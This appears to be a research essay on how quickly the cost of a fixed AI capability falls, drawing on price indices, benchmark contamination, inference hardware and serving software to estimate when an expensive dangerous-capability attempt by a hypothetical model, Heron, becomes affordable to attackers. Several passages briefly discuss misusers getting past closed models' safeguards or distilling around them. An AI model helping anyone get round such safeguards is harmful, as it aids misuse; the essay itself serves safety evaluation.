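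Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. In logs, one version of the index rose by 0.31 a year, another rose by 0.79 and a third fell by 0.48. Every interval included zero, so the result was inconclusive.

The main problem was that Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months. The per-task data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest way to reach some score in Epoch AI's data over the same months. Zhu therefore says that the series cannot test the thirteenfold estimate, and withdrew a per-task result that appeared in the paper's first version. The failure to establish a fall here does not show that costs stayed level.

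An older study by Erol and colleagues, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, measured the expected cost of a correct answer, which is much like Irregular's cost per success. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on another, so even with this measure, the rate of decline depends on what is being tested.

### Following the cheapest model or the whole market

Suppose ten models can each do a certain task for $10. A year later they all still cost $10, but an eleventh model can do it for $1. The lowest price for the task has fallen from $10 to $1, while the average price has fallen only to $9.18 and a matched-model index shows no change.

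All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. An economist tracking the typical price should include the ten expensive models, but a tester who wants to know who can now afford the task needs only the eleventh.

But if the eleventh model is closed, its developer's safeguards may keep criminals from using it, and the price that matters for them is then that of the cheapest *open-weight* model that can do the job. For open-weight models on the price-performance frontier, Gundlach and colleagues found *r* = 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on the mathematics test. The mathematics figure is well below the 11.7 for all frontier models, though the intervals overlap. An evaluator who expects a developer's safeguards to hold could reasonably use the slower open-weight rate.

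The choice between cheapest and average prices does not fully explain the difference between estimates. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed capability level. That price fell by a factor of 1.6 a year (0.46 in logs) for models above the January 2025 median, and by a factor of 2.3 (0.84 in logs) for models above the top quarter's cut-off. Both factors are far below 13.

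Counting tokens instead of tasks probably explains some of the remaining gap. Model age probably explains some too, since the median model of January 2025 was already well behind the leaders. Zhu's data also begin later than Epoch AI's. How much each factor contributes is unclear.

Which models a study includes can matter as much as any of this. For 56 models with usage records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, Zhu's quality-adjusted index fell by 1.94 a year in natural logs during 2025, or *r* = 7, which is within the MIT range. When Zhu weighted the models by usage, *r* rose to about 22. The sample is small and the intervals are wide, but the increase suggests that the low headline rate comes partly from counting rarely used listings as much as popular ones.

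Costs at the cheap end of the market appear to have fallen during the flat period in 2026. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a software company's blog post, reports that the cost per task at one level of Artificial Analysis's capability index fell from $1.22 in February 2026 to 2.2 cents in August. A third of that index's weight is on multi-step agent work, so it is closer than a science exam to the tasks that concern safety testers.

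This result covers only one level of capability over half a year, so it shouldn't be converted into an annual rate. But it shows that the lowest price of reaching a given capability can fall sharply around the same time as an index of the whole market stays flat. Timing may also explain part of the difference, because GPT-5.6 Luna, the very cheap model behind the 725-fold fall on GPQA Diamond, came out around the end of Zhu's period, and Zhu's data can pick up a new model a month late.

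### Test questions that leak into training data

Models train on text from the internet, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks, a problem researchers call contamination. A contaminated model scores higher on the test than its real ability justifies. An old test is more likely to be in the training data of newer models, so contamination tends to make progress look faster than it is.

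Suppose a 2024 model scores 60% on a public test for $1 a question. In 2026, a small model also scores 60%, for 5 cents a question, but it was trained on some of the questions and would score only 50% on fresh ones. The cheapest model that would score 60% on fresh questions costs 20 cents a question. A study using the public test would find a 20-fold fall in cost, when the real fall was fivefold.

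Zhu checked for contamination in the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. Zhu planned to compare models released before and after each benchmark's publication, but this was impossible for seven of the ten because nearly every model in the data was released after the benchmark. Zhu also tested whether models from different years did better or worse on a benchmark than their overall capability would predict. Six of the nine benchmarks that could be tested this way showed such differences. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so might other changes in how developers train models from year to year.

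Removing the six suspect benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings, but the measured fall in price changed much more. Zhu's three ways of handling uncertainty in the capability scores had given annual falls in log price of 0.51, 0.75 and 0.89. Without the suspect benchmarks they gave 0.34, 0.35 and 0.38, and two of the three intervals then included zero. The drop from 0.51 to 0.34 could be due to chance, but the other two drops are too large for that.

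The rate can change this much while the ranking stays the same because a quality-adjusted index depends on how much more customers pay for each step up in capability. Dropping the six benchmarks roughly halved that premium under two of the three methods. In the earlier example, models one step higher cost 75% more, so an improvement of one step counted as a 43% fall in price. If they cost only 32% more, the same improvement counts as a 24% fall.

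Zhu's audit is a reason to treat the thirteenfold estimate with some suspicion, particularly for GPQA Diamond, a public test from 2023, although it does not apply directly because the estimate uses scores on individual benchmarks rather than a combined scale. Costs fell more slowly for game puzzles than for mathematics, which is consistent with mathematics problems having leaked. It is equally consistent with genuine improvement, since developers have trained models heavily on mathematics, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this training raised scores without directly raising the cost of running the models. Testers could avoid the problem by tracking the cost of reaching a fixed score on dangerous-capability tests that they keep private, provided they record the tokens and prices each time.

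## What makes the same capability cheaper?

Estimates of *r* are based on prices and test scores, so they show how fast costs have fallen but not why. The cause matters for a safety test because some savings make a model like Heron cheaper to run, while others apply only to its successors.

What a user pays for a task is the product of four numbers:

cost per task = *N* × *F* × *u* × *m*

*N* is the number of tokens the task needs, as before. *F* is the number of arithmetic operations per token. *u* is what the provider spends per operation, including the cost of idle chips. *m* is the provider's margin, defined here as price divided by cost. The price per token is *F* × *u* × *m*.

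Suppose Heron does 200 billion operations per token and its provider spends $25 per 10¹⁸ operations. A million tokens then cost the provider $5. If *m* is 2, the user pays $10.

Because the factors multiply, modest gains in each can add up to a large fall in cost. Suppose a successor to Heron uses half the tokens and a third of the computation per token, while the cost per operation falls by a third and *m* drops from 2 to 1.5. The cost per task falls twelvefold (2 × 3 × 1.5 × 1.33), from $10,000 to about $830, though no single factor improves more than threefold. This is close to the thirteenfold yearly fall that Roodman measured. Someone still using Heron would benefit only from the cheaper operations and the lower margin, and would pay $5,000.

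### Chips and memory

To answer a request, a model first processes all the tokens in the prompt in parallel. It then generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. At each step, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives specifications for running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a rack of 72 linked NVIDIA GB200 chips. The model uses 32 billion parameters for each token, which take up 16 gigabytes at half a byte each. The rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes a second, so fetching the parameters takes about 28 microseconds. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition, and the rack can do all 64 billion operations in about 0.09 microseconds. With only one user, the arithmetic units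 would therefore be idle nearly all the time.

The speed of text generation often depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, so a chip's advertised computing speed can be a poor guide to how fast it generates text. NVIDIA's newer GB300 rack does 50% more 4-bit operations per second than the GB200 rack but has the same memory bandwidth. It also has about 50% more memory, which lets it hold more users' work at once.

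Storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces the amount of data to move. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, says in its *AI Inference Glossary* that developers train most models in a 16-bit format and that engineers judge the accuracy of lower-precision versions against it. A trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits and 500 at 4 bits. Newer chips can also do more 4-bit operations per second than 16-bit ones. Rounding loses information, but engineers limit the loss by giving each small group of numbers its own scale factor, a technique called block scaling. A provider can lower a model's precision after release, so next year's cheaper Heron might not score exactly the same as the one the testers saw.

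Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300.

These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets and don't account for memory bandwidth. They also leave out most of the benefit of lower precision, because the measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 8 bits therefore gets the same score at both precisions.

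*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li combined this index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So each unit of 8-bit capacity became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. Total capacity also grows when companies buy more chips, so a 4.6-fold rise doesn't mean a 4.6-fold fall in cost.

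The next generation of hardware may bring a bigger jump. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its Vera Rubin system produced over ten times as many tokens per kilowatt as a GB300 system running the same model, Kimi K3. In the runs compared, the GB300 system handled 48 requests at once and the Vera Rubin system handled 1,024. The result is provisional and depends on requiring at least 50 tokens a second for every user. A criminal who can leave an agent running overnight doesn't need that speed and would probably see a smaller difference. The comparison also leaves out what the systems cost to buy.

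### Smaller models

A model does about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so using fewer parameters cuts *F* directly. In an earlier post on inference efficiency, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues call the number of active parameters the most important factor in the price of serving a model.

One way to reduce the cost of a capability is distillation, which trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The developer has the teacher answer a large set of questions with its reasoning written out, then discards answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run. The student is trained to predict the remaining answers token by token, so it can imitate the reasoning instead of discovering it by trial and error. A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible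 next token, which contain more information than the one token it produced.

Distilled models tend to lose robustness. Epoch AI describes heavily distilled models as more brittle and notes that they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the true fall in costs may be smaller than the measured one. I would expect a brittle model to fail at a long attack on an unfamiliar network, even if it matches the model it was distilled from on a science exam. I would be less confident of this if somebody distilled the attack skill itself.

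A developer can also overtrain a small model, which means training it on far more data than would make the most economical use of the training computation. Training then costs more for the same quality, but every token afterwards is cheaper. Suppose an extra $20 million of training produces an equally capable model at half the size, saving 50 cents per million tokens. The developer recovers the money after 40 trillion tokens. Meta's employees used 60 trillion in one month, according to a figure Epoch AI cites, so for a popular model the extra training could pay for itself quickly.

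A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Parts of its network consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token, so it does about 3% of the parameter arithmetic that a dense model (one that uses every parameter for every token) of the same size would do.

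The saving in memory is smaller. When the rack serves many users at once, their tokens together use nearly every expert, so it has to read nearly all of the 500 gigabytes, though it can share that reading among the users. A hobbyist running a single request avoids most of the reading but still has to store all 500 gigabytes.

Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models made up much of the open-weight price-performance frontier at moderate and high costs, while dense models were cheapest at the lowest accuracy levels. Dense models also seemed to level off at about 60% correct on GPQA Diamond. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the design, because the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may also have been trained better.

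### Serving the model

Batching uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. The serving software groups requests from many users into a batch. At each step, it fetches the parameters once and uses them to generate the next token for every request.

Epoch AI calculates that a GB200 rack takes about 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds to move the data for *B* users, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. The 869 milliseconds are spent fetching the model's parameters, which is done for all the users together. The rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second with 100 users and about 667,000 with 870, which cuts the hardware cost per token to about a sixth. Beyond 870 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding more users only slows the responses.

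This calculation is idealized. After calibrating its full model against 111 test runs on real hardware, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the rack's output by more than a third. Long prompts also reduce the benefit of batching. With 25,000-token prompts, batching stops helping at 130 users rather than about 870. An attacker running an open-weight model privately has no other customers to share each parameter fetch with, but could batch a hundred attempts at the same task.

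The key-value cache avoids repeated work within a request. As the model processes a token, each layer computes a key and a value for it, which are lists of numbers the model uses to draw on that token when it processes later ones. The software stores these so that the model processes each token only once. Without the cache, the model would have to process about 8.5 million tokens, instead of 9,000, to write 1,000 tokens after an 8,000-token prompt.

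The chip must also reread the cache for every token it writes. For Kimi K2.6, the cache for an 8,000-token prompt takes up about 280 megabytes per user. It would be much larger if the model didn't compress the keys and values it stores. Compression roughly triples the arithmetic for this part of the work but leaves much less data to move, which saves time overall when memory is the bottleneck in writing, as it usually is. The compression is part of the model's design, so a provider can't simply switch it on for an older model.

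Prompt caching extends the same idea across requests. The provider keeps the key-value cache after the model answers and reuses it when the next request begins with the same text. This suits agents, which resend their whole history at every turn. In the coding and office tasks that NVIDIA describes, the median history grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.

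An agent that adds 1,000 tokens to its history on each of 100 turns submits 5.05 million input tokens in total, of which only 100,000 are new. At $5 per million, that costs about $25. Gundlach and colleagues put the price of cached tokens at around a tenth of the usual rate, which reduces the cost to about $3. SemiAnalysis explains that to reuse cached tokens, providers must route each conversation to a machine that holds its cache, and move caches to slower memory when the fast memory fills up.

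Speculative decoding speeds up the writing stage. A small draft model proposes the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. The software keeps the tokens that match the main model's own predictions, and each one saves a full pass through the main model. Epoch AI estimates that the best implementations triple the rate of writing at a fixed batch size. They don't speed up reading, so the overall gain is 1.6-fold to twofold.

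The four factors in the cost equation multiply, but two improvements to the same factor may overlap. For example, speculative decoding and batching both use idle arithmetic capacity, so their gains don't fully multiply. Speculative decoding adds nothing on a rack whose arithmetic units are already busy.

Improvements in serving software can still be very large. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), from a venture capital firm, reports that an AMD chip served the model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens a second in February 2026 and 3,660 in May. The gain came from three changes to an open-source program, with the same chip and model. The software presumably suited the chip badly to begin with, since the gain was nineteenfold. The company doubleAI, which sells such optimization, reports in *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) that it reached three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely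 used serving program, for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the same type of chip. Chen, Patel and Nishball write in *InferenceMAX™* (2025) that hardware generally improves in yearly jumps, while software improves continuously.

### Fewer tokens

Newer models can often reach the same answer with fewer output tokens. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens and GPT-5.2 used 5 million, so *N* fell by a factor of 8.6. The total cost fell only about threefold, which implies that each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much as an o4-mini token. A threefold fall in eight months corresponds to an annual factor of *r* ≈ 5.

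Developers can train models to reason more concisely. Epoch AI's example is Anthropic, which made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Models can also now do more reasoning in a single pass, without writing out the steps. Epoch AI notes that this may require larger models, in which case a lower *N* comes with a higher *F*. That could explain why GPT-5.2's tokens are more expensive, but so could a higher margin, and we can't tell which from the price alone.

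### Margins and the MIT split

Few outsiders know AI companies' margins. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT models have a gross margin of 50%, which makes *m* equal to 2, and that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. If so, competition could at most halve the price of the GPT models before OpenAI began selling at a loss. Margins may be higher on new capabilities if companies charge the early premium that Roodman and Bye suggest.

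Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effects of competition, hardware and better methods. They reasoned that anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. The price trend for open-weight models should therefore mostly reflect technical progress, not changes in margins. They estimated the effect of competition by dividing the overall price trend by the open-weight trend. They then divided the open-weight trend by the fall in hardware costs and called the remainder algorithmic progress.

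| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Multiplying the last three rows gives the first, apart from rounding. The algorithmic factor of about 3 covers everything left over, including smaller models, shorter reasoning and better serving software. Its 90% intervals are wide, from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 on Mock AIME.

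The hardware figure assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. Epoch AI's newer estimate, that computing per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, would barely change the result. The doubling that Epoch AI found after mid-2024 would lower the algorithmic factor to about 2.3. The right hardware figure is probably in between, because providers keep running older chips alongside new ones.

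The competition figure is less certain. The large gap on Mock AIME could mean that closed developers cut their margins, or that they found better ways to train models for mathematics. In the second case, some of the 2.5 should be attributed to algorithmic progress.

The threefold rate also applies only to models on the price-performance frontier. Among all open-weight models, the hardware-adjusted factor on GPQA Diamond was 0.85, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.7, so there was no clear progress. Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with a study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025, after controlling for hardware. If that gain took two years, it was only about 1.8-fold a year.

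Their earlier post used a different exam and compared the current prices of older and newer models, so that every model ran on current hardware. One method gave an algorithmic factor of 3 to 4 a year and another gave about 12. The post also found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices, which particularly lowers the cost of long agent runs, where most of the tokens are input.

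### Which savings reach a model already released

| Change | Factor it lowers | Does it help a released model? |
|---|---|---|
| Newer chips | *u* | Yes |
| Lower precision | *u* | Yes, with some risk to accuracy |
| Batching and speculative decoding | *u* | Yes |
| Prompt caching | Average *F* | Yes |
| Distillation, overtraining, mixture of experts | *F* | No, they produce a new model |
| Training for shorter reasoning | *N* | No, though better prompts and tools can save some tokens |
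| Competition | *m* | Yes, if the provider cuts its price |

So Heron can make several of the largest savings itself. But Zhu found that the prices of models already on sale hardly fall. A provider that finds a cheaper way to serve its closed model can keep the savings or spend them on the next model, so users may never get a lower price.

Users of an open-weight model can rent newer chips and install better serving software themselves, so the cost of running the model can fall while the provider's listed price stays the same. An evaluator estimating the cost of an attempt with open-weight Heron should therefore calculate it from chip rental prices and current serving speeds, and use the listed price only if it is lower.

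Others can also achieve the savings that need a new model, without waiting for Heron's developer. Anyone with the weights can use Heron to teach a smaller model, or train Heron itself to reason more briefly. If the weights are closed, a competitor can still collect Heron's answers and train a smaller model on them, as long as Heron's safeguards don't block them.

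## How long until an unaffordable budget becomes affordable?

Heron's testers set aside the $10,000 attempt because they thought nobody likely to misuse the skill would pay more than $100. How long that judgment stays right depends on the gap between those two amounts and on the annual price factor *r*. A hundredfold gap closes in less than two years with one published value of *r*, but takes 66 years with another.

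### Calculating the wait

Let *B* be what an attempt costs today and *A* the affordable budget. (In the inequality for Heron's verdict, *B* stood for the affordable budget. Here it stands for the cost, *N* × *p*.) If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it is *B*/*r*ᵗ. The attempt becomes affordable when that equals *A*, which means *r*ᵗ = *B*/*A*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

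*t* = ln(*B*/*A*) / ln(*r*).

For Heron, *B*/*A* is 100. With *r* = 10, the wait is 4.61/2.30, or two years. Epoch AI works through a similar case, in which an imaginary AI can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. At the fast end of Epoch AI's range, *r* = 10, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the slow end, *r* = 5, it would cost $2,000 after two years.

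The table gives the wait for three sizes of gap.

| What *r* describes | *r* | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap | Thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a score (Roodman) | 13 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| Frontier models, fast end (Gundlach and colleagues) | 10 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| Frontier models, slow end (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
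| Whole market at fixed quality (Zhu) | 1.7 | 4.5 years | 9 years | 13.5 years |
| Models already on sale (Zhu) | 1.07 | 33 years | 66 years | 99 years |

Zhu's yearly log falls of 0.51 and 0.07 are already ln(*r*), so the last two rows simply divide by them.

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the gap, each factor of ten adds the same wait, which is one year at *r* = 10. An attempt that costs $1 million today is within the budget that RAND assigns to a crime syndicate. It would come within an individual professional's $10,000 budget after two years and an amateur's $1,000 budget after three. If *B* is already below *A*, the formula gives a negative number, as it did for state agencies on the day of Heron's release.

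Because of the logarithm, an error in *A* also matters fairly little when costs fall fast. If the true affordable budget is $200 instead of $100, the date is less than four months earlier at *r* = 10, but ten years earlier at the rate for models already on sale. Someone who can keep retrying should use Heron's cost per success, about $16,700, as *B*, which adds less than three months at *r* = 10.

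Mistakes about *r* matter more. For software fixes, Gundlach and colleagues gave an interval from 0.7 to 32, so a hundredfold gap might close in 16 months or never. With Zhu's interval, the nine years in the table could be anywhere from 5 to 42.

A constant *r* is also a simplification, since Roodman and Bye found that it drops from 75 to 4.7 over a score's first two years. If the slowdown is steady and *r* then stays at 4.7, a tenfold gap for a new skill would close in 7 months instead of the 11 implied by *r* = 13, and a hundredfold gap in 16 months instead of 22. A thousandfold gap would take about 2.7 years either way, because the slower rate later cancels the early gain.

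### Why the answers range from 2 years to 66

The top row of the table is about the price of a capability, whichever model provides it, and the bottom row is about the list price of a product already on sale. Both can apply to Heron. Its own price might barely change in the two years it takes for other models to offer the same capability for $100.

Of the 203 models that Zhu could price in both July and August 2026, 72% did not change in price. Zhu compares this with microprocessors, where the posted prices of existing chips stopped changing and an official index that tracked those prices understated how quickly computing was getting cheaper.

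The 66-year figure extends an 18-month trend far beyond the time that anyone is likely to still be selling Heron, so it is not a forecast. It does show that waiting for a tested model's list price to fall is a poor way to find out when its abilities will become cheap.

The list price can miss savings even for the tested model itself. Suppose Heron is open-weight and its first host charges $10 per million tokens, then a second host offers it for $4. Zhu's matched-model index treats each host's offer as a separate listing, so it records no fall, even though a user who switches hosts pays 60% less. Zhu's prices also exclude discounts for cached prompts, work that can wait, and large customers.

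A released model can also get cheaper to use, even if its listed prices stay the same, because someone improves the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for one model on a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. With ARC Prize's standard software, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000. With software that also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9% for $19,000.

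So a skill usually becomes cheap through newer models or, if the weights are open, through competing hosts and better software. Testers should use the fast rates of price decline to estimate when a skill will be cheap. The slow rates help with narrower questions, such as whether many more people will soon be able to afford a particular closed model's expensive setting and try to get past its safeguards.

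### GPQA Diamond: 30 cents to a twenty-fifth of a cent

The 725-fold fall in the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond gives a way to check the formula against events. According to Roodman and Bye, the cheaper of the two results came from GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released on July 9, 2026, at $0.0004 a question. The starting point was about 30 cents, with a model released on January 31, 2025. (They call that model o3, but o3 did not go on sale until April. The date fits o3-mini.)

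A tester who applied *r* = 13 in January 2025 would have expected the cost to fall about 40-fold by Luna's release, to three quarters of a cent. The actual cost was nearly twenty times lower than that. Over this period *r* was close to 100, so a hundredfold gap would have closed in about a year.

Roodman and Bye picked this case to illustrate how fast prices can fall, so prices probably fell faster here than in most cases. At Luna's launch price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 buys at most 67 tokens, even if the question were free. Luna must therefore have answered with almost no written reasoning, which helps explain why the fall was so large on this test.

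A saving like that is possible on a multiple-choice exam such as GPQA. An agent attacking a computer network has to type commands and read the output, however capable it is, so it will always need more than a few dozen tokens. An *r* taken from GPQA may therefore be too high for a long task. Other ways of cutting costs, such as smaller models and newer chips, still apply.

### ARC-AGI-1: thousands of dollars to $12

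o3-preview, the early version of o3 that ARC Prize tested in December 2024, is closer to Heron's situation. It used an enormous budget, and the result looked too expensive to matter much in practice.

ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 private puzzles in two configurations. It scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle, at about $26 per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which used 57 million tokens and cost $4,560 per puzzle. In December 2025, ARC Prize announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, and called this a 390-fold improvement in one year, according to the software developer Willison, who quotes the announcement.

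At *r* = 10, a tester who considered $100 a puzzle affordable in December 2024 would have expected to wait about 20 months. GPT-5.2 Pro brought the cost well below $100 in under 12 months, to no more than 2.5 times the $5 that ARC Prize paid people to solve a puzzle. If the cost has since fallen at even the slowest rate in the MIT range, an equal score now costs less than paying a person.

The starting figure is uncertain, though. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so its cost is estimated from another model's prices. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported in April 2025 that ARC Prize had raised its estimate from about $3,000 a puzzle to perhaps $30,000 after switching to o1-pro's price. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's $80 per million tokens, which gives the present $4,560. All three estimates use the same number of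 tokens, but they put the fall over the year at 260-fold, 390-fold or 2,600-fold. A tenfold error in *B* moves the forecast by a year at *r* = 10, which is tolerable for a rough date but makes the figure a poor basis for measuring *r*.

The cost probably fell so much faster than average partly because o3-preview was at the expensive end of a shallow capability curve. Raising its score by 12 points took 172 times as much computation, or about five points for each tenfold increase. A newer model that scores five points higher at every budget can therefore reach the old score for a tenth of the cost. Heron's curve rises 30 points per tenfold increase, so a successor would have to score 30 points higher at every budget to save as much in the same way.

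Where extra budget buys very little, a modest improvement in the model can make the last few points cheap. Testers can easily dismiss those points beforehand because they look extremely expensive.

The o3-preview model that ARC Prize tested in 2024 never became cheap. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 released in April 2025 was a different model, adapted for chat, and that OpenAI did not offer customers as much computation as o3-preview had used. The released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. The skill became affordable eight months later through GPT-5.2 Pro, though someone who watched only o3 would have concluded that it had become harder to buy.

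An equal score also may not mean equal ability. ARC Prize (2025) believes that models are now overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and its successor ARC-AGI-2, because the private puzzles resemble public ones that are well represented in the training data. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colors used in ARC puzzles, although its instructions mentioned neither colors nor ARC. ARC Prize can't tell whether the overfitting is intentional or how much it improves scores.

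This weakens the comparison but probably doesn't invalidate it. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, so both models had trained on this kind of puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize had expected o3-preview to score under 30% even with a high budget, while OpenAI measured GPT-5.2 at 52.9%.

The ARC tests also show that the formula can't be used without a *B*, which exists only if some model can do the task at some price. When GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, its strongest version scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive test on which GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9%. Nobody could have calculated at that point when a score of 90% would become affordable, because nobody knew of any budget large enough to reach it.

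### GPT-5.6 Luna: a fifth of the price, with gaps

Luna also shows that judging a cheap model by one score can be misleading. It came out eleven weeks after GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's flagship, and cost a fifth as much per token. Treating the two models as equally capable and extrapolating the price drop to a full year would give an *r* of about 2,000.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares Luna with GPT-5.5 on the 23 benchmarks for which OpenAI reported scores for both. Luna did better on 9 and worse on 14. It did better on seven of ten tests of agent and professional work, and worse on most tests of academic knowledge, mathematics and image understanding.

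The table uses scores from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) and includes Terra, which OpenAI priced between Luna and its flagship, Sol. OpenAI ran the security tests with reduced safeguards.

| | GPT-5.5 | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $5 and $30 | $2.50 and $15 | $1 and $6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.6% | 92.9% | 92.3% |
| MRCR (recall from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens of text) | 81.5% | 89.6% | 41.3% |
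| Capture-the-flag (short hacking exercises) | 88.1% | 91.8% | 85.2% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating flaws in complex software) | 45.8% | 57.7% | 48.9% |
| ExploitBench (turning a flaw into control of a program) | 47.9% | 52.9% | 33.2% |
| LifeSciBench (life science research) | 50.4% | 56% | 51.2% |
| GeneBench Pro (long genomics analyses) | 12% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

Luna scores within about a point of GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, so the price of that skill appears to have fallen by a factor of five. But Luna falls well short of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, which is much more relevant to a cyber threshold. The cheapest of these models to match GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench is Terra, at half the token price. A tester who relied on GPQA Diamond would therefore have overestimated the relevant price drop, using a factor of five instead of two.

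Even the factor of five compares only token prices. For some browsing and computer-use tests, OpenAI says only that Luna came close to GPT-5.5's best result at less than half the estimated cost, so Luna may have needed more tokens. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) compared Luna with Sol, whose tokens cost the same as GPT-5.5's. Luna cost about 80% less per task, in line with the difference in token prices, but scored 51 on the firm's general index, against Sol's 59.

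The weak recall could matter a great deal in a long attack. An agent may find a password early on and need it hundreds of steps later, when its history can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. It might get around this by keeping notes. Luna also beat GPT-5.5 on another test involving long texts, GraphWalks, at both lengths tested. In that test, a model has to trace connections through a large network written out as text. Neither the recall score alone nor the GPQA score shows whether Luna could carry out a long attack.

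A dangerous task usually draws on several skills in sequence, and small weaknesses add up. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row in 54% of attempts. At 93% per step, it will do so in only 23%. A test of single steps would show the two as nearly equal. (Agents can often notice a mistake and try again, which narrows the difference.)

Training a model for one kind of test can also raise its score on that test by more than it raises the underlying ability. Kaliaperumal gives the example of Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record, but was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 on Witness, an independent set of puzzles.

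The gaps in a cheap model's abilities may be temporary. Kaliaperumal estimates that Luna would score 92.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against the 74.9% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5, its flagship of August 2025. Those figures come from different test set-ups and cover only software repair, but they suggest that a cheap model may match a flagship on a few tests within weeks and on others only after a year or so. The later date matters for a threshold, because that is when a cheap model can do the whole task.

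The budget for some tasks may never become affordable. Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which a model cannot be a strong general agent, however well its developer distills it. If so, the cost of a long dangerous task would fall more slowly once models reached that size, and further savings would have to come from chips, serving software and shorter reasoning. The formula does not include this minimum size, so it becomes less reliable as the gap grows.

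For these reasons, *B* and *r* should describe the same task. If a developer measures *B* on its own hacking test but takes *r* from a science exam, it is estimating a date for hacking from how fast exam answers got cheaper. That may be the best guess available until the developer has run its own test on several generations of models. In the meantime, it would be sensible to calculate the wait with *r* = 5 as well as *r* = 13, which gives a range of about 1.8 to 2.9 years for Heron.

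### When the affordable budget grows too

So far *A* has stayed at $100. If the affordable budget grows by a factor of *s* each year, it will be *A* × *s*ᵗ after *t* years, and the formula becomes

*t* = ln(*B*/*A*) / (ln(*r*) + ln(*s*)).

If the amount people are willing to spend doubles each year (*s* = 2), the wait for a hundredfold gap falls from 2 years to about 18 months at *r* = 10, and from 2.9 years to 2 at *r* = 5. The effect is much larger when prices fall slowly. The wait falls from 9 years to 3.8 at Zhu's whole-market rate, and from 66 years to 6 at the rate for models already on sale.

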